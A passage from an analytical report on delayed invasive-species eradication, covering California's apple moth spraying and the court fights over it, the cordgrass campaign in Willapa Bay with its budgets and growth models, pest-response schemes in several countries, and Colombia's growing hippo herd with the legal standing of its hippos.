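Mating disruption works best in sparse infestations, probably because males in a dense population can come across females without following a scent trail. So as the population grows, m rises and the same spray becomes less effective. This was a good reason to act early, but also a reason to doubt that the method would work where moths were already plentiful. By March 2008, 71 percent of the moths trapped had come from southern Santa Cruz and northern Monterey counties.

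### The illness reports

Aircraft sprayed the Monterey Peninsula in September and October 2007, and parts of Santa Cruz and northern Monterey counties in November. About 285,000 people lived in the sprayed areas. Hundreds reported coughs, shortness of breath, headaches and other symptoms. Carey and his co-authors mention a previously healthy infant who nearly died of respiratory distress.

California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) and two other state agencies reviewed the complaints. OEHHA's *Summary of Symptom Reports in Areas of Aerial Pheromone Application* (2008) counts 643 reports, but 180 were duplicates or did not concern human symptoms. That left 463, and a late batch raised the number to 487. Breathing problems appeared in 70 percent of the 463. Doctors submitted only 44 reports. These covered ten people with a history of asthma, seven of whom had a flare-up.

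The agencies could not link the symptoms to the spray, but they could not rule out a link either. No medical test shows whether someone has been exposed to Checkmate, and fewer than a quarter of the reports gave a date or place of exposure. The symptoms were also common. In a 1991 survey, 15 to 25 percent of adult Californians had had irritated eyes, wheezing or headaches in the previous week without knowing of a cause. At that rate, tens of thousands of people in the sprayed areas would have had such symptoms in any week even without spraying.

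Of the 37 patients whose doctors recorded complete dates, 27 fell ill on the day of exposure. People who fell ill that day were also the most likely to blame the spray and see a doctor about it, so the timing is weaker evidence against the spray than it looks. Less than an ounce of anything other than water landed on each acre, which makes widespread harm unlikely. A few people with asthma could still have reacted, and OEHHA could not settle the question even after further toxicity tests. The state would have had a much better chance of finding out if it had arranged, before the first flight, to collect reports in a standard way from both sprayed and unsprayed towns.

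### How the courts stopped the spraying

The first court orders did little to slow the programme. In October 2007 a Monterey judge, Robert O'Farrell, blocked a round of spraying hours before it was due to begin. He wanted evidence about an ingredient linked to asthma in spray-painters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Activists hail halt to spraying for apple moth* (2007). He lifted the order nine days later. On 1 November Judge Paul Burdick refused to stop the spraying in Santa Cruz County because the county could not prove that the spraying would harm the public, as Democracy Now!'s *California Judge OKs Controversial Pesticide Spraying* (2007) reported.

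Proof was hard to get while the manufacturer was asking the courts to keep the ingredients secret. By the end of October the state's agriculture secretary, A. G. Kawamura, had listed all eleven in a letter to a legislator, but the proportions stayed confidential.

In April 2008 Burdick had to decide whether the moth was dangerous enough to justify skipping the environmental review, and this time the state lacked proof. He ruled on 24 April that the threat was too small, according to The Almanac's *Governor halts apple moth spraying* (2008). The same day, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger suspended spraying until at least mid-August for more toxicity tests. On 12 May O'Farrell also ordered the state to complete a review before it sprayed Monterey again, according to *Court Halts Aerial Spraying of Untested Pesticides Over Monterey* (2008), a statement by HOPE, the group that had sued.

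In June the state abandoned aerial spraying over cities and said it would instead release sterile moths, so that wild moths that mated with them would have no offspring. Grist reported that officials insisted scientific progress, not the outcry, had led them to change the plan. That is hard to believe in full, because opponents had collected 30,000 signatures, 32 cities and counties had passed resolutions against the programme, and the laboratory was still building up its colonies of sterile moths.

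### From eradication to control

The programme continued on the ground, with twist-ties soaked in pheromone and other treatments. In February 2010 CDFA published its final environmental report, which covered seven years of eradication. Two weeks later APHIS told the state that the moth had spread too far to eradicate with the tools available. Kawamura certified the report anyway and approved seven years of control, which meant keeping the moth's numbers low and eradicating only small outlying groups.

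Earthjustice's *California Court Approves Statewide Pesticide Plan to Control Harmless Apple Moth* reports that opponents sued again and lost in the trial court, although the judge removed aerial spraying from the plan. In 2015 the California Court of Appeal ruled in the opponents' favour. CDFA had made eradication the objective and then declined to study control as an alternative because control would not eradicate the moth. The judges called this objective "artificially narrow", since the real purpose was to protect crops and native plants, and control might do that too. The report would therefore have been unlawful even if CDFA had kept eradication as its goal.

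The judges noted evidence against the opponents' description of the moth as "innocuous", and did not decide that it was harmless. But according to Carey and his co-authors, the ruling ended the remaining treatments and left only the quarantines.

### How far the moth had already spread

The case for eradication depended on the moth having arrived recently. Surveys in 2005 had caught none in areas where it later became common. In 2009 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined this evidence when it reviewed APHIS's draft reply to two petitions against the programme. The committee thought that trapping before 2007 had probably been inadequate. Trapping that began in 1960 had left out San Francisco and Santa Cruz, from which the moth seemed to be spreading. The moths' genetic diversity also suggested several introductions over an unknown period.

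Trappers caught 10,285 moths in 2007 and 62,346 in 2008. APHIS took the rise as a sign that the population was growing, but the committee pointed out that staff had also been setting more traps in more places. Trappers had found the moth in nine counties by September 2007, and the quarantine covered 13 by 2009, but in some of the added counties the wider trapping may have revealed moths that were already there.

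The programme did have some apparent successes. In January 2008 CDFA (2008) announced that it had eradicated small, isolated infestations in Los Angeles and Napa counties. The moth is now established in both. Either some moths survived or others arrived later, and both explanations are reasons to doubt a plan to clear the whole state.

Carey and his co-authors conclude that eradication was never possible. They argue that the moth lived in gardens, wild land and farms across some 2 million acres, and that nobody had evidence that pheromone could eradicate it even from a small area. Three of the four had argued against the programme when it began, and the fourth works for an environmental health group, so they aren't neutral. But the advisory scientists could cite no earlier success, and mating disruption works least well in dense infestations like the one in Santa Cruz.

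### The damage forecasts

The National Academies committee agreed that APHIS was entitled to treat the moth as a pest requiring action. The law sets no minimum level of damage, so some potential for harm was enough. A news release was therefore headlined *Light brown apple moth classification for eradication and quarantine was justified* (2009). The committee was much more critical of the science behind that decision.

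A forecast of crop losses multiplies the value of the crops within the pest's reach by the share it will destroy, so errors in the two figures multiply too. APHIS's map of where the moth could live accounted for extreme cold but not heat, which limits the moth severely. If one ten-by-ten-kilometre square was suitable, the economists counted the entire county as at risk. This mattered most in California's hot Central Valley, where farmers grow many of the state's most valuable crops.

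In one place, APHIS assumed that 5 percent of the crop would be lost, while the studies it relied on gave 1 to 2.3 percent as most likely. That alone would make a forecast two to five times too high. The largest figure, $9 billion in potential trade-related losses, was based on restrictions by other countries that the committee called "extreme (and presumably unlikely)." The committee also found that APHIS had not explained why it thought eradication was the best option, and urged it to study whether eradication was feasible and worth the cost.

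More than four years later, APHIS kept the classification in its final reply, *Response to Petitions for the Reclassification of Light Brown Apple Moth* (2014). Carey and his co-authors complain that its economic argument had barely changed since 2007 and 2008.

### The damage that followed

APHIS (2021) ended the federal quarantine in December 2021, citing "the absence of significant damage in commercial agriculture". By then it had exempted more than 100 kinds of crops and garden plants from the rules. CDFA went further in the *Initial Statement of Reasons* for its proposal to repeal the state quarantine, writing that the moth "has not caused economic damage within California".

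The sprays farmers already used against similar caterpillars also worked on the light brown apple moth. Native insects helped control it too. Parasites attack an average of 34 percent of the moths in California, according to CDFA's *California Pest Rating Proposal* (2021). Daniel Harder, a botanist, and Jeff Rosendale, a nursery owner, had visited New Zealand to see how growers there lived with the moth, and reported that it would not do enough damage to justify eradication. CDFA had dismissed their report as "unfounded and scientifically unjustified".

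The original fears had some basis, since the moth destroyed over 15 percent of the apples in one experiment in Tasmania. CDFA also acknowledges that some damage in California may have gone unreported and that the moth may be harming native plants, though researchers have rarely studied this possible harm. The evidence for no economic damage is much stronger for farms than for forests and scrubland.

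Most of the costs that did arise came from rules about the moth. Nurseries had to hold back plants until inspectors certified them. Canada and Mexico still treat the moth as a quarantine pest, so Californian exporters must meet special requirements and the state must keep trapping, according to CDFA's *Light Brown Apple Moth Federal Order Revocation* (2022). A successful eradication would have spared exporters these requirements. Carey and his co-authors put the cost of the 14-year programme at $100 million to $200 million.

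### Whether the halt cost California anything

Eradication was probably not feasible when the courts intervened, so the answer to the first question of the delay test is probably no. On the second question, the state had the money and had scheduled flights for June and August 2008, so it would have resumed spraying that summer. It is much less likely that the state could have kept spraying over millions of people every month for another five years. The moth may well have grown beyond what the programme could handle during the halt, as APHIS said in 2010, but that matters little if the programme could not have eradicated it anyway.

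The delay test leaves out whether the species was worth removing. Halting an eradication is a loss only if the threat was real and removal was possible. In California, the threat to farming turned out to be small, and removal was probably impossible.

Officials in 2007 didn't have the benefit of hindsight. Let q be the chance that the threat is real, p the chance that the campaign succeeds, L the loss it would then prevent and C its cost. On money alone, the attempt is worth making if

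q × p × L > C

Suppose the moth would have cost farmers $133 million a year for ten years, and the campaign would have cost $100 million. The attempt would be worthwhile if q × p were above about 7.5 percent. Officials who trusted the forecast could reasonably have gone ahead even if they doubted they would succeed. But the calculation leaves out any harm to the people under the aircraft, and it depends heavily on L and q, which the National Academies committee found poorly supported.

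The opponents helped to correct this mistake. Their lawsuits stopped the spraying, and their petitions forced APHIS to put its reasoning in writing, where outside scientists could examine it. The entomologists among them were right about the damage and probably right about eradication, but the residents' fears for their health remain unproven. The case doesn't show that protesters are usually right about a pest. Protesters in Apulia doubted that *Xylella* was killing the olive trees, and the trees kept dying. Officials can't judge from the public's anger whether objectors are right, but they can ask independent scientists to check the forecast before the campaign begins.

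### What skipping the review did to public trust

An environmental review would have required CDFA to describe its plan, compare it with alternatives and answer objections in writing before the first flight. Residents instead learned of the plan from press releases, news articles and a few public meetings. Many first heard about the ingredients during a court fight over keeping them secret. When people then fell ill, the same agencies that had gone ahead without the usual checks assured them that the spray was safe.

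APHIS also never published its quarantine rules for public comment. The National Academies committee thought the agency had missed a chance to explain itself by not doing so, and that it may have made public concern worse by refusing to discuss eradication in its reply to the petitions. The committee named public support as one of the main conditions for a successful eradication and thought it debatable whether APHIS had that support. California's fish and game department had faced a similar loss of trust after the first poisoning of Lake Davis, but it was able to try again.

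In autumn 2008 the governor signed two laws in response. They required the state to hold hearings on alternatives and list every ingredient before any future aerial spraying programme, according to Pesticide Action Network's *Light Brown Apple Moth in California*. About a decade later, KQED reported that the moth dispute had led environmental groups to challenge how CDFA treated invasive insects in general, and that a Sacramento judge had ordered the state to stop spraying chemicals against the insects until it proved it could spray safely.

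## Cordgrass in Willapa Bay: slow money and divided responsibility

California had a lead department, emergency powers and aircraft ready within months of finding the apple moth. Washington State, by contrast, took about a century to name an agency to lead the work against smooth cordgrass (*Spartina alterniflora*), an Atlantic marsh grass that invaded Willapa Bay, a shallow estuary on the Pacific coast. Opponents of herbicides slowed the work, but for most of that time there was too little money and nobody was in overall charge.

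The grass arrived in the late 1800s as packing around oysters from the east coast. It spreads through underground stems and floating seeds. Its patches grow together into meadows two metres tall, which trap mud and turn open tidal flats into marsh where shorebirds can't feed. Patten, O'Casey and Metzger report in *Large-Scale Chemical Control of Smooth Cordgrass (Spartina alterniflora) in Willapa Bay, WA* that the bay supplies about 17 percent of US oysters and that 200,000 to 300,000 shorebirds stop there during their yearly migrations.

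### Many owners and no one in charge

*A Review of Spartina Management in Washington State, US* (Hedge, Kriwoken and Patten, 2003) records that oyster growers complained about cordgrass in 1942 and that the state's wildlife department recommended eradicating it in 1979. In the mid-1980s the grass covered about 120 hectares (300 acres) of Willapa Bay. The bay's federal wildlife refuge wanted to mow it or smother it under black plastic, but other agencies refused permission because they feared for other species.

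By 1993 five state agencies, three federal agencies and ten local governments had some say in controlling the cordgrass. One state department managed the public tidelands, another issued water permits, and two more had to review work in the water. Tribes had a policy against using pesticides on their land. Hundreds of private owners held parts of the flats, and the agencies needed their permission to work there.

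Private owners had little reason to act alone. Seeds from a neighbour's meadow could drift in on the next tide, and one season of control could cost more than the land was worth. Even the refuge's plan, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Control of Smooth Cordgrass (Spartina alterniflora) on Willapa National Wildlife Refuge* (1997), ranked areas for treatment by owner, starting with federal land.

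The state completed an environmental review in 1993, but it covered several weeds in general terms and acknowledged that little was known about how well some of the methods worked. After two years of conflict, the Washington State Legislature in 1995 accused agencies of "ignoring the long term implications of delay and inaction". A version of the bill warned that further delay would make control much more expensive and less likely to succeed. The final law put the state's agriculture department in charge, removed one permit requirement, simplified another and declared an emergency.

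This helped, but slowly. The agencies began to share equipment and divide up the work, with the refuge mowing and another agency spraying afterwards. They still disagreed about which habitats to protect first, and the new lead agency had very little money.

### Permits and appeals

The 1993 review allowed only one herbicide, glyphosate, which works poorly on muddy leaves and needs hours to dry before the tide returns. In 1997 a group called the Ad Hoc Coalition of Willapa Bay appealed against the water permit for spraying. The state's appeals board let the spraying continue but tightened the conditions (Reeves, 1998, *Progress of the Spartina and Purple Loosestrife Control Programs*). It lowered the wind limit from 10 miles an hour to 5 and raised the time the plants had to stay dry from four hours to six. The coalition appealed again in 1998.

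In May 1999 the Washington House of Representatives voted 93 to 1 to restore the looser limits. Its *House Bill Report SB 5670* (1999) lists oyster growers, the Nature Conservancy and the National Audubon Society among the supporters, and nobody testified against the bill. The drying time went back to four hours in 2000, but the stricter wind limit stayed.

The worst legal setback came from a case unrelated to cordgrass. After a federal appeals court ruling about an irrigation district, Washington's ecology department decided that anyone applying herbicide to water needed a federal discharge permit. The department had never issued one for this purpose and did not create one until 2002. Murphy (2002), in *Progress of the 2002 Spartina Eradication Program*, reports that crews therefore used no herbicide in the 2001 season. He estimates that the grass in the bay spread by 500 to 1,000 acres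 that year, when it should have shrunk by several hundred.

### The budget and the grass

The table combines figures from the state's progress reports with an estimate for 2004 by Patten and his co-authors. "Solid acres" means the area the grass would cover if it all grew in one unbroken meadow. The budget is the agriculture department's actual or planned spending in Willapa Bay for the fiscal year that began that July. Other agencies also spent money, so the last column understates the total.

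| Season | Grass in the bay (solid acres) | Acres treated | Department's budget for the bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 3,250 | 742 | $115,000 |
| 1998 | | 450 | $202,000 |
| 1999 | | 600 | $151,000 |
| 2000 | 4,000 | 800 | $188,000 |
| 2001 | 4,500 | 900 | $467,000 |
| 2002 | 6,800 | 1,804 | $927,000 |
| 2003 | | 6,000 | |
| 2004 | 8,600 | 5,700 | |
| 2005 | 6,500 | 5,000 | $525,000 |
| 2006 | 3,250 | 3,150 | $410,000 |

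The acreage figures are rough. Even the highest estimate of growth in 2001 would bring the total to only 5,500 acres, so the earlier figures were probably too low. But the budget clearly lagged behind the spread of the grass. The Washington State Department of Agriculture's *Spartina/Purple Loosestrife Report to the Legislature* (2000) warned that at current funding "we will never eradicate this habitat destroyer in Willapa Bay". The department asked for another $1.48 million over two years, and the legislature granted nearly all of it, tripling the programme's budget. Crews could not spray in 2001, the first season under the new budget.

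### How much must die each year

As with trapped animals, removal has to outpace growth. If crews kill K of the bay's N acres in a year and the rest then multiplies by g, the infestation shrinks only if

K > N(1 − 1/g)

If the grass spreads by 20 percent a year, roughly the rate the department assumed, crews have to kill more than a sixth of it every year for the infestation to shrink. For 4,000 acres, a sixth is about 667 acres.

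In 2000 crews treated 800 acres, but the agencies estimated that the cordgrass died on only about 300 of them. At 20 percent growth, the remaining 3,700 acres would become 4,440, close to the 4,500 that the department expected. Hedge and his colleagues criticise reporting acres treated because the number can look good while the infestation grows.

The next table starts with 4,000 acres and 20 percent growth and varies only the number of acres killed.

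| Acres killed each year | Acres left after five years | Years to finish | Acres killed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7,274 | never | no limit |
| 667 | 4,000 | never | no limit |
| 1,000 | 1,023 | 7 | 6,028 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 3 | 4,480 |

Killing 300 acres a year leaves the bay better off than doing nothing, but the state would have to pay for it forever and would still lose the flats. If every acre costs the same to kill, doubling the yearly budget from 1,000 acres to 2,000 lowers the total bill by about a quarter, so a legislature that spends less each year to save money ends up paying more overall.

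Cordgrass grows faster in some places than in others, so it matters where a limited budget is spent. Taylor and Hastings (2005), in *Finding optimal control strategies for invasive species*, built a model that sorts the plants by how densely they grow. Scattered plants spread faster through their roots but produce fewer seeds than plants in a meadow, partly because little pollen reaches them. Biologists call this kind of disadvantage in sparse populations an Allee effect. Taylor and Hastings then used a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the best plans and recombines them, to find the best way to divide each year's budget.

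Which plants to remove first depended on the budget. With little or moderate funding, crews could eradicate the grass only by starting with the scattered plants. With more money, crews did better to start with the dense meadows, presumably because they could destroy the main source of seed before it produced many new patches. Because nobody could count on future budgets, Taylor and Hastings recommended starting with the scattered plants.

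The agencies had moved in that direction in 1999, when they gave up on the heavily infested areas and concentrated on keeping the grass out of cleaner ones. This was sensible with the money they had, but they still couldn't afford to kill enough of the grass, and the meadows kept growing.

### The turn after 2003

In 2003 crews treated 6,000 acres, more than three times as many as the year before. Washington State Magazine's *Lonely, Beautiful, and Threatened Willapa Bay* (2004) reports that they killed nearly ten times as much grass as in any earlier year and gained ground for the first time. Part of the money for this work probably came from a failed plan to have a contractor destroy the grass by machine. The department had set aside $790,000 over two years for the contract, but the only bidder withdrew in December 2002, and the agencies agreed to spend the money together.

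From June 2004 the Washington State Department of Agriculture (2004) let licensed crews spray a better herbicide, imazapyr, on the tidal flats. Patten and colleagues date the first real progress to that year, although they also mention imazapyr treatments at one large meadow from 2003. Their account fits the measured areas better than the magazine's does. The bay still held about 3,500 solid hectares of cordgrass in 2004, close to its peak of 3,600, and the area halved during the 2005 season. The extra money seems to have let crews treat far more ground, and the herbicide then made the treatment last.

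Imazapyr also allowed the same budget to treat more cordgrass. Mowing followed by glyphosate, the best of the old methods, cost $1,700 to $3,700 a hectare. At that price, holding the infestation at 4,000 acres would have cost about $460,000 to $1 million a year, even if the treatment had killed every plant it touched. Imazapyr cost about $600 a hectare in early trials, so the same calculation gives about $160,000 a year, less than the department's budget for the bay in 2000. Crews could spray it from aircraft and large tracked vehicles, covering more than 20 hectares a day, compared with at most two hectares for a crew with hand-held equipment.

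The state could probably have had imazapyr sooner. Trials had shown by 2000 that it worked very well, but the department didn't begin its environmental review until 2002. Hedge and colleagues complain that state rules hindered the search for alternatives to glyphosate, while programmes in New Zealand and Australia were already using other effective herbicides in the 1990s.

Federal money helped eliminate the large cordgrass meadows. *Spartina Eradication Program 2006 Progress Report* (Murphy, Taylor and Phillips, 2007) puts the refuge's funding at $1.4 million for the 2006 season, when crews treated every known site in the bay for the first time. Within five years of 2004, the grass shrank from 3,500 hectares to 100. The effort has cost more than $30 million over three decades, peaking at over $2.4 million in one year.

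### What the objectors got right

People who disliked the spraying in the 1990s had a fair complaint, since much of it didn't work. Glyphosate sprayed from the air killed only about 30 percent of the grass, and the department gave up aerial spraying in 1999. There was less support for their fears about shellfish, as a University of Washington study in 2000 found that residues were unlikely to exceed the legal limit for food.

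Some groups still objected after imazapyr came into use. According to HeraldNet's *Efforts to wipe out spartina succeeding* (2007), the Swinomish tribe farther north refused to use it near its clam beds and dug up the grass or covered it with fabric. HeraldNet's *Oyster farm wins right to not use herbicide on its shellfish beds* reports that an oyster company in the bay got a county order to use herbicide overturned in court. Patten and colleagues describe a similar case in which a court told the owner to mow several times a year instead, but the grass still set seed. They expect such disputes to cause only a slight delay.

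Shorebirds came back quickly. On three former meadows, observers had counted almost none while the grass was dense, but within a few years of treatment they counted up to about 800 per hectare in ten minutes. Only 208 hectares, about 6 percent of the former cordgrass, turned permanently into native salt marsh. The birds' return doesn't rule out slower effects of the herbicide, but leaving the grass in place would very probably have been worse for them.

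### Whether the window had closed

In 2003 Hedge, Kriwoken and Patten wrote that delay had let the grass in Willapa Bay spread too far to eradicate "with current control techniques". Patten's trials helped to get imazapyr approved, and within about six years crews had removed 97 percent of the grass. The 2003 judgment was reasonable at the time, but it applied only to glyphosate, mowers and the budgets then available.

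Waiting was still expensive. Treating the original 120 hectares for three years would have cost about $1.3 million at the highest price for mowing and glyphosate. Nobody can be sure it would have worked, although crews later used those methods to keep much smaller outbreaks elsewhere in the state under control. On the delay test, eradication was plausible in the 1980s, but the state had neither the money nor an agency ready to do it. The refusal to let the refuge mow was therefore only a small part of the failure.

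Eradication has also taken longer than forecast. In early 2007 Murphy and colleagues expected the state to be essentially free of cordgrass by the end of 2010. The Action Coordination Team's *Spartina Eradication Plan* aimed to clear the whole West Coast by 2018. According to Patten and his co-authors, the last stage is slow because two searches a season found about 68 percent of the remaining plants, and the herbicide completely killed only 53 percent of those it reached. Multiplying the two rates gives a yearly decline of about 36 percent, close to the 35 percent they observed.

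At that rate, the roughly 1,400 plants treated in the bay in 2016 would take until 2035 to disappear. A single missed patch could set the work back by years. In 2010, one patch a metre wide produced about 5,000 seedlings.

Across the state, cordgrass fell from more than 9,000 solid acres in 2003 to 6.4 in 2025, according to KIRO 7 (2026). Crews had cleared 80 of 202 infested sites. But Morning Ag Clips' *State continues quest to eradicate invasive Spartina in June* (2022) put the total at about two acres that year, so the grass has recently gained ground, including at salmon restoration sites in Puget Sound. Washington has made eradication feasible again after it looked out of reach, but it has not finished the job and must keep paying people to walk the shore.

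### Agreeing on money and command beforehand

Washington worked out who would pay and who would lead only after the grass had covered thousands of acres. Australia's governments and farm industries try to agree on both before a pest arrives. Under the Emergency Plant Pest Response Deed, in force since 2005, they sort pests into four categories according to who gains most from eradication. Governments pay the whole cost for pests that mainly threaten the public or the environment. Industry pays 80 percent for pests that mainly threaten business, and 20 or 50 percent for the two categories in between.

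The parties that pay for an eradication also decide together whether it is feasible and worth the cost. Growers can claim payment for crops that officials destroy, which gives them a reason to report a pest early. Florida's citrus owners had to spend years in court for similar payments.

The results are mixed. Australia found citrus canker in 2018 and had eradicated it by 2021. Varroa mites, which kill honeybees, turned up at the port of Newcastle in June 2022. The deed prevented an argument over money, and the partners quickly agreed on a large eradication campaign. They abandoned it in September 2023 because the mites had gone undetected for longer and spread further than anyone had thought.

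The European Union relies on deadlines. Under Regulation 1143/2014, a member state that detects a newly arrived species on the EU's list must notify the Commission without delay and begin eradication within three months. It has two months to claim an exemption, for example because eradication is technically unfeasible or the cost would be out of proportion to the benefit. For species already widespread, it has 18 months from the listing to put management measures in place.

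Such a deadline can be weak. Italy's measures against the grey squirrel were due by early 2018, but it approved its national plan about five years late. The regulation creates no dedicated fund for the work, and the Commission's main remedy is a lawsuit that can take years. The deadline for new arrivals may work better because the job is smaller. Italy's removal of six squirrels from a new site in 2021 is consistent with that.

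Under New Zealand's Biosecurity Act of 1993, inspectors may enter land to look for a pest, though they need consent or a warrant to enter a home. They may also order owners to treat or destroy infested goods. A minister can briefly exempt an eradication from the usual planning law, and owners can claim compensation for losses. These powers helped staff search gardens for the large white butterfly.

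They don't guarantee speed, however. Officials found the painted apple moth in Auckland in 1999 and relied mainly on ground treatment for more than two years before spraying the suburbs from aircraft. Residents protested, as Californians later did, but officials continued and declared the moth eradicated in 2006.

France and Britain responded very differently to the Asian hornet, which preys on honeybees. People first noticed it in south-western France in 2004, but the government did not formally classify it as a threat to bees until December 2012, and even then left beekeepers' organisations to lead the response. By then the hornet had spread across much of the country. Britain had a response plan and a responsible agency, the National Bee Unit, before the first hornet reached the mainland in 2016, and inspectors found and destroyed its nest within weeks. Early preparation probably explains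 part of the difference, but the Channel also limits how many hornets reach Britain, and no similar barrier slowed their spread through France. British inspectors destroyed 72 nests in 2023, and genetic tests the following spring showed that some hornets had survived the winter there.

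## Hippos in Colombia: affection, courts and an animal's legal standing

Colombia's hippos are popular, unlike cordgrass and hornets, which have so few admirers that the delays in removing them came mostly from problems with money and organisation. In 2009 the authorities knew of about 28 hippos, few enough for a small team of marksmen to kill. But the first shooting caused an outcry, a judge banned any others, and the country now has at least 200 hippos.

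### From four hippos to 200

In 1981 the drug lord Pablo Escobar imported three female hippos and one male from the United States for his private zoo at Hacienda Nápoles, an estate between Medellín and Bogotá. The zoo closed after he died in 1993, but the hippos stayed because they were hard to move. They bred, and some wandered into the lakes and rivers of the Magdalena basin. No predator there hunts them, and the region lacks the harsh dry season that limits their numbers in Africa.

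Subalusky, Sethi and colleagues (2023) modelled the herd year by year in *Rapid population growth and high management costs have created a narrow window*. They assumed that hippos can breed from the age of three and live to 45 at most, and that a female in her prime has a calf every second year. They also assumed that nothing would limit growth in the coming decades, since the river could hold more than 20,000 hippos at the densities seen in Africa. The modelled herd grows by 9.6 percent a year and doubles in under eight years. They estimated 91 hippos at the end of 2022 and forecast 230 by 2032 and over 1,000 by 2050.

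The model fit five earlier counts well, which rose from 16 hippos in 2006 to 75 in 2020. But a 2022 census estimated the herd at about 200, according to Mongabay's *Colombia announces plan to cull Pablo Escobar's feral hippos* (2026). A herd of 75 can't grow to 200 in two years when each female has a calf every other year, so the earlier counts must have missed more than half the animals.

The census fits a rival model better. *A hippo in the room*, by Castelblanco-Martínez, Moreno-Arias and colleagues, estimates that the population grows 14.5 percent a year, and growth from four animals in 1993 to 200 in 2022 works out at about 14 percent. Scientific American reported the paper's forecast as 1,500 hippos within 16 years.

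The current figure is doubtful too. In November 2026 the environment ministry told Semana's *Exclusivo* (2026) that there were 200 to 220 hippos and that there would be 1,000 by 2035. If there were 200 in 2022, even the slower growth rate would give almost 290 by 2026. To grow from 210 to 1,000 in nine years, the population would have to increase by 19 percent a year, which is faster than in either model. Starting from 200 in 2022, it would need only 13 percent a year. The ministry is probably still using the old census, and the true number is probably higher.

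The ministry also expects the herd to level off at about 1,300 after 2037, presumably because food or space would run short. Subalusky and her co-authors expect no such limit for decades. The difference matters little for now, because both forecasts have the herd growing several-fold within 15 to 25 years.

### The shooting of Pepe

In June 2009 hunters with government permission shot a male hippo called Pepe, which the authorities considered a danger to farmers and fishermen. A photograph of the body surrounded by 15 armed men caused an outcry in Colombia and abroad. Protesters picketed the environment ministry, which was also planning to kill a female called Matilda and her calf, Hip. A judge then banned shooting hippos, although Colombian scientists objected.

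Eradication was very probably feasible in 2009. By the rule used for cordgrass, removing three or four hippos a year would have been enough to shrink a herd of 28. Even if the count had missed half the animals, removing seven or eight a year would have sufficed.

It is much less clear that the authorities would have killed the whole herd. They had planned to shoot three animals, roughly the number the herd grew by in a year. The ban took away their cheapest method, but there may have been no one ready to carry out an eradication anyway.

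The herd has since grown at least sevenfold, but it is still small enough to eradicate with the means available. Britain removed more than 34,000 coypus, and removing a few hundred hippos would be a much smaller job, even allowing for their size. Eradication would require money and a method that the courts and the public will accept.

### How non-lethal methods lengthen the job

After the ban, Cornare, the environmental agency for the area around the estate, turned to sterilisation. Vets in Genoa could sterilise a squirrel for about €100, but a hippo has to be captured, sedated and sometimes moved by helicopter first. History News Network's *Invasion of the Hippos* describes an early operation in which the team used an elephant tranquilliser and struggled to find the animal's testicles. David Echeverri, who led the operation, recalled, "It was horrible." By early 2023 vets had castrated only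 ten males, and staff had given 24 hippos a contraceptive vaccine.

Castrating males also does little until almost all of them are castrated, because one male can mate with many females. In Subalusky and colleagues' model, the population stops growing if the yearly survival of females falls by 9.5 percent. Stopping growth by reducing births instead would require a 77 percent cut, which means sterilising 93 percent of the fertile males. By November 2026 Cornare had castrated 58 animals. Even if all were males and still alive, almost half of the males in a herd of 210 would remain uncastrated.

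The table gives the model's results for a herd of 210, with costs in 2021 US dollars. Subalusky and her co-authors expected the herd to reach that size at the end of 2031 and used it to show the cost of waiting ten years, but the ministry's count has already reached 210.

| Method | Years until no hippos are left, treating all at once | Cost | Fewest animals a year that still works | Years at that pace | Cost |
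|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia by vets | 1 | $1.54 million | 19 | 38 | $5.29 million |
| Castrating males | 45 | $1.34 million | 21 | 58 | $3.98 million |
| Contraceptive darts, every year | 45 | $2.13 million | 168 | 95 | $5.58 million |
| Contraceptive in feed | 45 | $11.47 million | 168 | 95 | $30.04 million |

In the model, euthanasia costs about $7,300 per animal and castration about $12,800, though castration, which some people prefer, is slightly cheaper in total because only the males need it. But even if vets castrated every male this year, hippos would remain in the river for another 45 years, until the last ones died of old age. Any male the vets missed could go on fathering calves.

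A slow cull would also kill more hippos. If vets killed 19 a year, the herd would keep breeding and they would kill about 720 before they finished, compared with 210 if they killed the whole herd at once. If the herd grows by 14.5 percent a year instead of 9.6, they would have to kill at least 27 a year to make any progress. The ministry is less hopeful still, and estimates a 49 percent chance of eradication by 2046 if the authorities deal with 31 hippos a year for 25 years, which would have meant starting in about 2021.

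Actual costs have been higher than the model's. One castration in 2017 cost about $50,000. In April 2026 the government budgeted 7.2 billion pesos, or $2 million, for about 80 animals, which is $25,000 each. Having marksmen shoot the hippos would be cheaper than using vets, because nobody would have to capture the animals first, but Subalusky and her co-authors wrote in 2023 that shooting them was not legal.

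Exporting hippos removes them as surely as killing them, if someone will take them. In 2023 the government proposed sending at least 70 to India and Mexico. In November 2026 the ministry was still waiting for replies from foreign governments, although an Indian billionaire, Anant Ambani, had offered to pay for transport and shelter. A single shipment would also reduce the population only temporarily. If 80 of 210 hippos left, the remaining 130 would grow back to 210 in about five years at 9.6 percent annual growth.

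### What the Ohio court decided

A Colombian lawyer sued the government on behalf of "the Community of Hippopotamuses Living in the Magdalena River" to stop it from killing them. Standing is the right to bring a matter before a court. The citrus owners in Florida had it because they could lose their own trees. In Colombia, animals can sue to protect their own interests, according to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Animals Recognized as Legal Persons for the First Time in U.S. Court*. A person still has to decide what the animals want, and in this case the lawyer chose contraception.

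The lawyer wanted testimony about a contraceptive called PZP from two experts on non-surgical sterilisation who lived in Ohio. A US statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, lets any "interested person" in a foreign case ask a federal court for permission to question witnesses in the United States. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, helped file the request in the hippos' name, and Judge Karen Litkovitz granted it in October 2021. The group announced that a US court had recognised animals as legal persons for the first time, though it added that this was "with respect to that statute".

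The order only allowed the lawyers to question two people. The US Supreme Court had already held that the parties to a foreign case count as interested persons, and the hippos were a party in Colombia. The judge could therefore grant the request without considering whether an animal can sue in an American court. Law360's *Colombia's Cocaine Hippos Are Not Persons* points out that the hippos' right to sue came from Colombia. *Hippos Are Legally People?*, a commentary by the law firm Duane Morris that draws on the court record, calls the decision "perfunctory". The order didn't stop Colombia from killing the hippos or give them any rights in the United States beyond this one request, so it is weak support for the legal personhood of animals, let alone of AI systems.

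Legal standing also doesn't settle whose interests should win. If hippos can sue in Colombia, a lawyer could presumably sue on behalf of the river's manatees to have the hippos removed.

### From the invasive species list to a plan to kill ten

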